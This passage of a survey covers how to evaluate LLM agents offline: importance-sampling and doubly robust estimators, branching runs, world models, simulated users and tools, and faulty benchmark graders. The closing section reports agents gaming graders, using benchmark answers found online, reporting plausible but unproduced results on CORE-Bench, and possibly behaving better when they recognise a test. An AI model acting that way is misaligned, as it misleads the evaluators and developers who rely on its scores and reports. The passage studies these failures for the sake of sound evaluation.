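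Two standard refinements offer limited help. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this doesn't always reduce the variance. It changes nothing when the only reward comes from an end-state check, because every action comes before that reward. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which makes estimates steadier but adds some bias. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that it can still need a number of runs that grows as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

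For real language models, the ratios are far more extreme than 1.1. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on four benchmarks, with half of the evaluated agent's actions replaced by random ones. The weights of whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one run can outweigh all the others combined.

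### Doubly robust estimates and the trouble with text

A *doubly robust* estimator adds a second source of information, a model Q that predicts the score an action will lead to. For a single decision,

J_B ≈ average of Q(B's actions) + average of w · (R − Q(A's actions))

The first term is the prediction for B. The second corrects that prediction using Q's errors on the logged runs. Suppose Q predicts 80% success when the agent asks for consent and 50% when it doesn't. Its prediction for B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. On the logs, Q was 10 points too low for the runs where the agent asked and 10 points too high for the rest, so the weighted correction is (50 × 1.8 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.2 × 0.1)/100 = 8 points. The total is again 85%. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right, hence the name. For longer runs, the estimator makes a similar correction at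 every step.

All of these estimators need *overlap*, which means A must have some chance of taking any action that B might take. If A never offers an evening flight, reweighting A's runs can't show what would happen when B offers one. Overlap is very small when actions are free text. "Shall I go ahead?" and "Would you like me to book that?" serve the same purpose, but they are different actions with different probabilities. If B gives each word of a 100-word message 90% of the probability that A gave it, the ratio for the whole message is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

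Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, work out how this affects the doubly robust estimate. When nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction almost disappears and Q's errors remain. The occasional enormous weight also makes the variance large. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

### Forking a run

A *branching run* is the direct way to find out what would have happened. The tester restarts an earlier run at a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. This requires an environment that can be rebuilt, but no assumptions about probabilities. It also gives testers the true answers, which they can use to check estimators that need fewer resources.

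Gonuguntla did this for model switches on SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both compressed to fit on one graphics card and run at temperature 0. After one model finished its run on a task, Gonuguntla returned to the points 30% and 70% of the way through. At each point, the software started a fresh container, repeated the recorded commands, gave the agent the recorded history and let it continue. One branch continued with the other model, and a control branch continued with the same model to measure how much runs vary without a switch.

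The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, with all but one of 11,702 repeated commands returning the same status code as before. The experiment included about 900 runs across six sets of 30 tasks. These sets covered both directions of switching, two levels of difficulty and a version with a reminder about the step limit.

Gonuguntla compared each branch's later commands with those of the original run, using the same edit count as Rabanser and colleagues' sequence score. The last two columns show the usable share of the original run's later steps, which are those before the first difference.

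| Switch | Fork | Later actions rewritten, switch | Same, control | Steps still valid, switch | Same, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 94% | 67% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% | 23% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% | 16% | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, replay scores at least 92% of the remaining steps in situations that never arose. About three-quarters of the early switches changed the very next command. These figures must be read against the controls, because the small model changed 67% of its own later actions when it continued from the same point without a switch. The switch from large to small gives the clearest evidence, since the large model was much steadier in the controls.

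The measure is also strict because it compares the exact text of the commands. It treats two different commands that search for the same word as a difference, and it counts every later step as invalid even if the files are identical. Some of those replayed steps were probably still usable.

Gonuguntla also tested replay's predictions. Replay assumed that switching to the second model would produce that model's own logged result on the task. This agreed with the branches 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. Replay was wrong in all five cases where it predicted success or the branch succeeded. It missed three rescues by the larger model and predicted two successes that didn't occur, so always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

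Five cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the three rescues came from only two tasks. The original runs solved between 0% and 3% of their tasks, partly because of the tight limit of 50 steps. On tasks spanning the full range of difficulty, the larger model ran out of steps without submitting anything in 24 of 30 runs. The study shows convincingly that replay starts from the wrong situations, but it provides little evidence about how far replay would misjudge agents that usually succeed.

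### The same switch with stronger models

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, supply much of the missing evidence, although they were studying cost and quality and didn't set out to test replay. They switched models in live runs on SWE-bench Verified, and the whole study took 58,000 runs. The seven switch points depended on how long the first model's runs usually last. The earliest was the step by which 5% of its runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had. The second model received the full history and the edited files. The rates below are averages over the seven points and cover only tasks that the first model hadn't finished by the switch. Applying the replay rule to their results means predicting that a switched run will do as well as the second model does alone:

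| Switch | First model alone | Second model alone (replay's prediction) | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% |

Replay would have been 10 and 16 points too high for the switches to a stronger model, and 11 and 17 points too low for the switches to a weaker one. Ganz and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task, but errors of that size, averaged over seven switch points, are well above the usual noise. The midpoint between the two models would have been within a point for Claude and off by 4 and 6 points for GPT, but the tester could not have predicted that from the logs.

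The result also depends on what the second model inherits. When Ganz and colleagues kept Luna's edited files but deleted its history, Sol's success rose from 67.5% to 79.7%. Deleting Sol's history before Luna took over lowered success from 81.0% to 75.4%. So a weaker model's reasoning can hold back a strong model, and a stronger model's reasoning can help a weak one. Neither effect appears in logs of each model working alone.

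Static scores can also be far too low. In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of successful runs with the cheapest class of model that still let the task pass. A router fails a run in this static test if it picks too cheap a class at even one step. One rule-based router failed 39 of 40 SWE-bench runs in the static test, but in live use it solved 73 of 100 tasks, against 74 for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The labels were still useful as training data. A router trained on them solved 75 of the 100 tasks at 53% lower cost than Opus.

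### How much identical runs differ

Variation between runs limits every method that starts from a log. In Gonuguntla's controls at temperature 0, the small model departed from its own earlier run in more than 90% of branches and the large one in about half. The two models used different compressed number formats, so the difference may come from the serving software as much as from the models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces such variation to individual tokens. Token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely change between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 can shift considerably.

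Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each on 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical tests. Most runs diverged from one another within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the spread in any of the six pairs of model and harness, and in one pair it cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. It is therefore a poor way to make logs more reusable, since it may change the agent being measured.

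An agent can also behave differently across runs that receive the same verdict, so comparing verdicts alone misses those differences. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated clinical tasks five times under identical conditions and found 38 groups of runs in which the agent's medical orders differed but the verdict didn't. In 36 of those groups, every run failed.

Logs can also contain actions that the agent never took. Some graders determine the correct end state by carrying out the right actions in the same environment object that recorded the agent's actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found the grader's actions mixed in with the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Anyone using those records to estimate another agent's score would have credited the first agent with the grader's correct actions.

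### Simulating the rest of the run

A *world model* is a model trained or prompted to predict what the environment will return after an action. The tester builds it from A's logs and lets B act in it. B's questions then get answers, though the answers are guesses. (User simulators apply the same idea to the customer alone.)

Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained their simulator without data from the agents to be evaluated. It turns each observation into a list of numbers and generates the next one by gradually removing noise. Because it generates the observation as a whole rather than word by word, an early wrong word can't cause errors in the rest. The agent reads the result and acts, and another part of the model predicts the reward. The average reward over many simulated runs is the estimate of the agent's performance.

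They tested it on question answering, a text-based science laboratory, household tasks and online shopping. In each case they made five versions of an agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, then compared how the versions ranked in the world model and in the real environment. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.82 over six settings and was positive in all of them. Importance sampling averaged −0.61, its weighted form 0.48 and a doubly robust estimator −0.15, even though these three used probabilities that a tester would normally lack.

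This result is clearly better than those of the classical estimators, but the test was easy. An agent that acts at random half the time is much worse than one that doesn't, whereas a developer usually has to choose between two good candidates. The uncertainty is also large because each setting has only five versions, and in one household setting the 95% interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that they tested only the ranking, not the predicted success rates.

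Another reason to distrust those rates is that the method steers each simulated observation towards futures in which the agent's own actions are likely. In a real environment, what the agent would do later doesn't affect which flights a search for Friday returns. The steering improved the rankings, but it could make the simulated world too favourable to the agent.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to simulate four text environments, using 40,000 to 70,000 runs by GPT-4o in each. They then compared the success rates of seven agents in the simulated and real environments. The averages were close in the three environments with fixed rules. In the science laboratory, agents succeeded 42.1% of the time in the simulation and 45.4% in the real environment. The gap was larger in WebShop, where a search can return almost anything. Agents there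 succeeded 21.8% of the time in the simulation and 30.2% in the real environment.

The average in the laboratory was close, but the errors for individual agents were large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 66% of the time in the real environment and 46% in the simulation, while GPT-4-turbo succeeded 37% of the time in the real environment and 50% in the simulation. As a result, GPT-4-turbo ranked second of the seven agents in the simulation but fifth in the real environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fourth in the simulation but second in the real environment.

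A simulated environment can produce nearly the same success rate as the real one by coincidence. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to act as a household environment. Agents succeeded on 97% of tasks in the simulation and 93% in the real environment. But when the researchers repeated the agents' simulated actions in the real environment, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one run, the agent used a "put" command that the real environment doesn't support. The simulator's output showed the object in place, and everything afterwards was consistent with that mistake.

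The paper's own system, Trace2Env, did much better. It extracts rules and examples from 40 recorded runs, keeps a separate record of the current state and checks each proposed change before accepting it. Agents succeeded on 88% of the simulated tasks, and 85% still succeeded when their actions were repeated in the real environment. In the science laboratory the figures were 87.5% and 60%, so the method still needs a lot of work. Repeating a fixed list of actions is a harsh test because the agent can't react to a real error message, but it revealed a failure that didn't show up in the simulated success rates.

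### When the missing information is a grade

OTROPE, the estimator by Xiang and colleagues, avoids probabilities altogether. It suits a company that has human ratings of an old model's answers and unrated answers from a new one. Language models judge all the answers, and the estimator corrects the judges' average for the new model by their errors on the old one:

J_B ≈ average judge score of B's answers + Σ wᵢ · (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

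This has the form of a doubly robust estimate, but the weights come from *optimal transport*. The method represents each question and answer as a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and chooses the weights that match the old rated answers to the new ones with the least total distance. Two differently worded requests for consent are now close together, which largely restores the overlap that was missing when comparing exact texts.

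Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of its rivals. For GPT-4, in comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, their estimates were off by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 9 to 13 for a doubly robust estimate with approximated weights. On a second dataset, their average error was 7 to 10 points, still the smallest of the methods tested, though it varied more between repetitions.

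The method assumes that judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. This assumption is doubtful for an airline, because "your refund is $70" and "your refund is $700" may count as similar even though only one is right. The method also needs B's actual answers. These are easy to get for single questions, but for a whole flight change, somebody would have to let B act first. Xiang and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work.

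### Reducing the choices

Importance weights become usable again if the tester groups replies into a few actions instead of treating every sentence as a separate one. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a deployed health coach with seven users, who rated 280 of its 350 replies. They reduced each reply to one of eight actions, based on which of three tools it used, if any, and whether it was concise or detailed. They also evaluated each turn separately, so the ratios didn't multiply over the conversation. They capped the weights at 50, which affected no more than 0.29% of cases.

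Always using a tool had a higher combined score than never using one (0.304 versus 0.044), but the 95% intervals overlap. Never using a tool did slightly better on user satisfaction and better on the unweighted measure of tool results and engagement. Always using a tool came out ahead only when the parts of the score were combined with weights that depended on each user's health literacy. Constant tool use was also estimated to harm confident users with low health literacy, but with seven users in four groups, that finding may rest on one or two people.

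Ozolcer and Bae don't claim to have estimated the long-run value of either policy. A search on turn three changes what the user asks on turn four, but the per-turn estimate treats the logged turn four as fixed. Replay makes the same assumption, though here it concerns only the effect of one turn on the next.

### Which method to use, and how to check it

Replay is defensible when no later step depends on the changed output, as with a single question or the last message of a run. It is also acceptable for choosing which candidates to test properly. Importance weights suit short tasks with few possible actions, and work best if the company records the agent's probabilities at the time and deliberately varies the agent's choices a little. The airline could randomise whether its agent offers one flight or three, and later use the same logs to estimate how other mixtures would perform. It should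 report the effective number of runs with each estimate.

World models are best suited to closed software with fixed rules and plenty of logs, including logs of failures. They become less reliable as B's actions diverge from A's. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how a simulator's responses drift from those of any real environment once an agent reaches states absent from its training data. If the environment can be rebuilt, branching runs are better than all of these methods for studying a change at a particular step, provided that each switch has a control.

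Robotics research shows one way to validate an estimator. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot-control policies from the same 300 starting positions in a standard simulator and in a learned world model. The true success rates ranged from 29% to 85%. The world model ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points and a maximum error of no more than 7. A second world model also had a high correlation, 0.91, but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which would matter to anyone choosing among the best. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares its simulated scores with a leaderboard from real robots and reports a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies.

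A comparable test for LLM agents would need unrelated models and several strong candidates of similar quality. The researchers would publish their estimates before running the agents, then compare the errors with those of trivial guesses, such as A's own success rate. They would also need to run each agent several times, because the score from a single run can vary by 6 points, which is too much to confirm an estimate to within 2.

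The airline could do a small version of this with records it already has. If it once assigned customers at random to two versions of its agent, it can estimate the newer version's success from the older one's logs and check the estimate against the newer version's actual results.

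## Do simulated users and tools behave like real ones?

An airline without a past experiment to learn from will probably test its new agent in a sandbox, where a language model plays the customer and programs or other models may stand in for the booking system. If these stand-ins are easier to deal with than real customers and software, the agent's success rate will be higher in the sandbox than in real use.

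### How a user simulator works

A user simulator is a model that plays the customer, working from a written brief that the agent never sees. The brief gives the customer's goal and may add a persona, such as an impatient traveller who writes in fragments. At each turn, the model receives the brief and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. The conversation ends when the model writes a stop marker or reaches the turn limit.

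*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed rules for its simulated users. An agent plans a trip in a group chat with several simulated travellers, each of whom has a hidden table of preferences. Each preference has one of four strengths, which determines the traveller's tone. Someone who must fly insists on it, while someone who would merely like to fly mentions it mildly. The travellers reveal one to three preferences in an opening message and may not volunteer any more. After that, they speak mainly when the agent addresses them or when a proposal conflicts with a strong preference. Without these rules, a helpful model playing a traveller might reveal everything at once, and the test would no longer measure whether the agent asks about preferences.

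Simulated users cost little enough to run after every change to an agent. They also avoid a privacy problem, since real groups plan trips in private chats that researchers can't easily collect. Testers can choose the type of customer too. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) replaced the default customer in an online-shop test with six personas that differed in cooperativeness, patience and assertiveness, and the average success rate of 12 versions of an agent fell from 47% to 27%. An airline could use the same method to test its agent on a hundred distrustful customers, who would be hard to recruit, provided that the simulated customers behave like real distrustful ones.

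### 451 people in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people covered every task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers and used the *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100, to measure how closely each model resembled the people.

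Four of the scores describe behaviour. Each combines several simple counts, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks". If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, their similarity is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The outcome score is 100 minus the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, taken across five bands of task difficulty. The ratings score compares models' and people's answers to a survey about the agent.

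The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. The last column shows how closely the groups of people resembled one another:

| Part of the index | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | How early and how densely the user gives details | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
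| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Outcome | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two-thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from style and ratings. On outcomes, DeepSeek-V3.1 was within four points of the human figure, and GPT-4o was even closer at 90.4, although its overall index was only 71.2. The outcome score is therefore more useful than the index to a developer who only wants to know the success rate, because the index gives equal weight to whether the simulator is as terse as a person.

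People were terse, with 29% of their messages containing three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed only the name and postcode. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

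Zhou and colleagues call this cooperative behaviour an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation gave lower rates than people did, but these models also scored poorly on the index and seemed to have trouble following their briefs. A lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator is more realistic, although the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites such a drop as evidence that realistic users expose hidden weaknesses.

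τ-bench's automatic grader also agreed poorly with the participants. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successful, and 33% of those that it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grader misses much of what customers care about. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similarly weak link but interpret it the other way. Their three human raters were satisfied with 40 of 150 conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40, or 57.5%, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. A customer can't see the airline's database, so a friendly but false confirmation may well satisfy her. On either reading, satisfaction and success need separate measurements. A simulator is a poor source for the first of these, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale.

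### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Before involving people, they ran the 115 tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between two tests could easily mistake a change of that size for an improvement in its agent.

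The human study used 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where three of the five had succeeded. The simulator therefore underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

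Part of the underestimate probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so it would have done better on some of the "0%" tasks in new runs with the same simulator. This selection effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because success rates on those tasks would tend to rise in new runs, towards the simulator's higher average. But with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could explain much of the drop.

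The simulation also matched speakers of some dialects better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success across the six levels of difficulty was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, so groups that the agent serves worse tend to show larger gaps. This is still a serious problem for an airline, because it could not tell from the simulated score which customers its agent serves badly.

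In both human studies, simulated customers were too polite and the agent's average success was lower with people. Rewriting the simulator's instructions did not reliably fix these problems in either study. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator a local name and city, which brought its results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants but moved them 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

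The two studies differ on how simulators distort results. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that simulators generally inflate success rates, while Seshadri and colleagues find errors in both directions, depending on difficulty. Both findings can be true, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average. The studies also disagree about length. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, so wordiness may depend on the model and the instructions.

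A weakness of both studies is that the people were acting. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Some of the human mistakes are misunderstandings that a realistic test should include. But a paid participant may also skip half of an assigned request, which a customer who wants her own $70 back is less likely to do. The true inflation may therefore be smaller than these studies suggest.

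### Simulated tools

Testers replace real tools for similar reasons. *ParaAgent (2026)* lists the cost, instability and privacy risks of live services. The simplest replacement is a *cache*, which stores real replies and returns them when the agent repeats a stored request. A *stub* is a small program that imitates the service by following set rules. A language model can also generate the replies. In *PhGPO (2026)*, the model receives the tool's description, the agent's request and the recent history, and writes a realistic result. *ParaAgent* combines a cache with a model trained on about 242,000 real requests and replies, and deliberately adds errors such as network failures.

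Cheng and colleagues stored about 250,000 real replies from ten travel tools. If a request isn't in the store, their software finds the eight most similar stored requests, and a language model writes a reply based on those examples. To check this, they ran four agents again with real services answering the requests that the cache couldn't:

| Agent | Group utility, simulated | Group utility, live | Average of other scores, simulated | Average of other scores, live |
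|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 10.54 | 54.62 | 54.45 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 9.69 | 36.84 | 37.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 7.14 | 41.33 | 40.78 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 | 6.92 | 26.88 | 27.11 |

The scores are nearly equal and the agents rank in the same order. The two conditions could differ only on requests missing from the cache, but these made up between a third and almost two-thirds of the total, so the model wrote many of the replies. Still, the test is lenient, because the agents only look things up and never book anything, and one of the checks compares the plan's prices with the tools' replies, so a price invented in a reply can pass.

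Simulated tools are much less trustworthy when a request changes the system's records. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a system's current records, a tool's code and a request, and had them predict the tool's reply and the updated records. The models left the records alone at least 99% of the time when the request changed nothing, but got the new records entirely right only 10% to 23% of the time when it did change them.

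These errors often didn't show in the replies. On requests that should have made three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the records wrong. In the flight change, the agent would read that the rebooking had succeeded while the old seat stayed occupied, and nothing would prompt it to check. The scoring is strict, since one wrong field fails the whole prediction and some fields depend on the computer's clock. The models also ran with extended reasoning off. Even so, the airline would be wise to let ordinary code update the records, as τ-bench does, and use a model only for lookups.

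Stubs can fail to reproduce the error messages of real tools. *MCP-Persona (2026)* compares imitations of 14 tools from the office app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Stubs written from the documentation alone returned generic errors, while those built by probing the real tools reproduced the specific codes and formats. An agent that could recover from a specific error such as "fare class closed" may be unable to recover if the stub returns only "request failed".

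### Which comparisons survive

If a simulator adds 14 points to every agent's success rate, the rates are wrong but the ranking is still right. The ranking can be wrong when the simulator helps some agents more than others. Suppose one agent asks customers what they mean and another guesses. They may do equally well with a simulated customer who explains everything in the first message, but the guesser would do worse with real customers.

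The evidence so far suggests that simulated users are more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating their success rates, at least when those rates are far apart. When Bodhwani and colleagues introduced their personas, success fell by 42%, but the working versions still scored above the deliberately broken ones. They also tested 25 agent configurations with two different models as the customer. A language model's ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the automatic grader's for one customer model and 0.93 for the other. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, the judging model preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps. These results don't compare rankings from simulated users with rankings from real ones, and the two τ-bench studies don't allow that comparison either, because each paired people with only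 one agent.

A simulator that scores high on realism can still rank agents wrongly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of tests each caught five or six of the ten, and all three missed the favouritism. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index barely distinguished sound simulators from faulty ones. The researchers' own tests caught all ten, though they designed the tests and the faults together. Scores on some of their measures improved when the simulator stopped too early, because it normally talked longer than real users and stopping early made it look more human.

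Checking a simulator against recorded sessions takes fewer resources. *SWE-WhatIf (2026)* finds actions by a coding agent that the real user objected to, then replays the session with one agent that repeats those actions and another that avoids them. If the simulator is faithful, the agent that avoids them should get the better result.

Only a test with people can show whether the simulated ranking holds for real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain with people and reporting whether the ranking changes. The airline could do this with five agents, including two that scored almost the same in simulation, and recruit participants who speak and write like its customers. By the formula for live trials, distinguishing a 64% success rate from a 74% one takes about 330 conversations per agent,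 or 1,650 for all five. The test would also measure each agent's success rate with people, but it would be too small to distinguish agents only a few points apart.

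## Does a pass mean that the task was done?

Even if a simulated customer behaves exactly like a real one, the run can get the wrong grade. The grader may reject a correct flight change or accept a run in which nothing happened. The agent may take a shortcut that wouldn't exist in real work, or recognise the test and behave better than it would with a customer. It may also remember the answer from training, in which case the pass can be correct but still a poor guide to how the agent will serve the next customer.

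Plain grading mistakes are the easiest to put into numbers. Let J be the true success rate, f the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and m the share of successful runs that it fails. The reported success rate is

P = J(1 − m) + (1 − J)f

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the grader passes 10% of failures and fails 5% of successes. The measured success rate is then 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 35.5%. The grader judges 91.5% of runs correctly, yet about one pass in five is false because 70% of the runs are failures and a tenth of those pass. With the same grader, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would score 86.5%. The errors cancel out only at a true success rate of about 67%, so the grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. It still ranks agents correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, but they often differ.

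### Faulty tasks and graders

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability being tested. A task to change a flight fails this requirement if the reservation is missing from the database. An outcome is valid if the verdict correctly reflects whether the agent solved the task. A grader fails this requirement if it passes an agent that never issued the refund it was asked to issue.

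The airline part of τ-bench falls short on both. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a ticket that was non-cancellable, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

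The way the researchers searched for faulty tasks made a correction in the other direction very unlikely. They started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and their instructions to the language models that helped with the search covered only failed runs. They were therefore likely to find tasks that were unfairly hard and to miss any that were unfairly easy.

Rabanser and colleagues relied on a separate review from Amazon, which found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. On the remaining 26 tasks, accuracy rose for all agents and calibration improved for many. A wrong answer key can fail an agent that confidently and correctly solved a task, making it wrongly look overconfident. Consistency didn't reliably improve, since an agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent.

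Faults like these are common elsewhere. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read 496 runs from four benchmarks of tool use. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts:

| Benchmark | Grader | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, shop tasks | Database comparison and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 9.8% |
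| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program that compares tool calls and final state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 30.5% |

In one wrongly failed run, a customer cancelled two bookings and asked what her other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader accepted only 1628, which included the bookings she had just cancelled. The paper lists this case under the shop tasks, although it is about an airline. In a wrongly passed run, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the grader didn't require any change to the database.

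The audit covered only one agent per benchmark and comes from a paper promoting its own benchmark, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A high error rate also doesn't necessarily mean a large bias, because wrong failures and wrong passes partly cancel out. On τ²-Bench the grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so the reported success rate was only 4.5 points too low.

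When the right response is to refuse, there is a particular risk that an agent will pass without doing anything. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-Bench where the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. On these tasks, an agent that crashes on its first step leaves the database in the same state as one that explains the policy to the user.

A grader can also overwrite the evidence it is supposed to check. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this fault in τ-bench. The grader runs the reference solution in the agent's own database and doesn't restore the state the agent left. The first score is correct, so the benchmark's own software is unaffected. But Chen's harness then scored each run again, which compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

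Chen rescored 4,320 runs by repeating the recorded tool calls on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. In the formula, m was zero and f was 83% overall, but f ranged from about 70% to 94% across agents, which was enough to change their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 0.3 points ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus, which was never a meaningful lead, to almost nine points behind.

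### Shortcuts

Agents can also get passes they haven't earned. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, distinguished two ways this happens. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates, such as a published answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic check without doing the job.

Kapoor and colleagues found eight runs of a web research benchmark in which the agent came across the benchmark's answers online. They describe three of these runs, and in two of them the agent continued without using the answers. On CORE-Bench, some agents that couldn't get a paper's code to work reported plausible numbers anyway.

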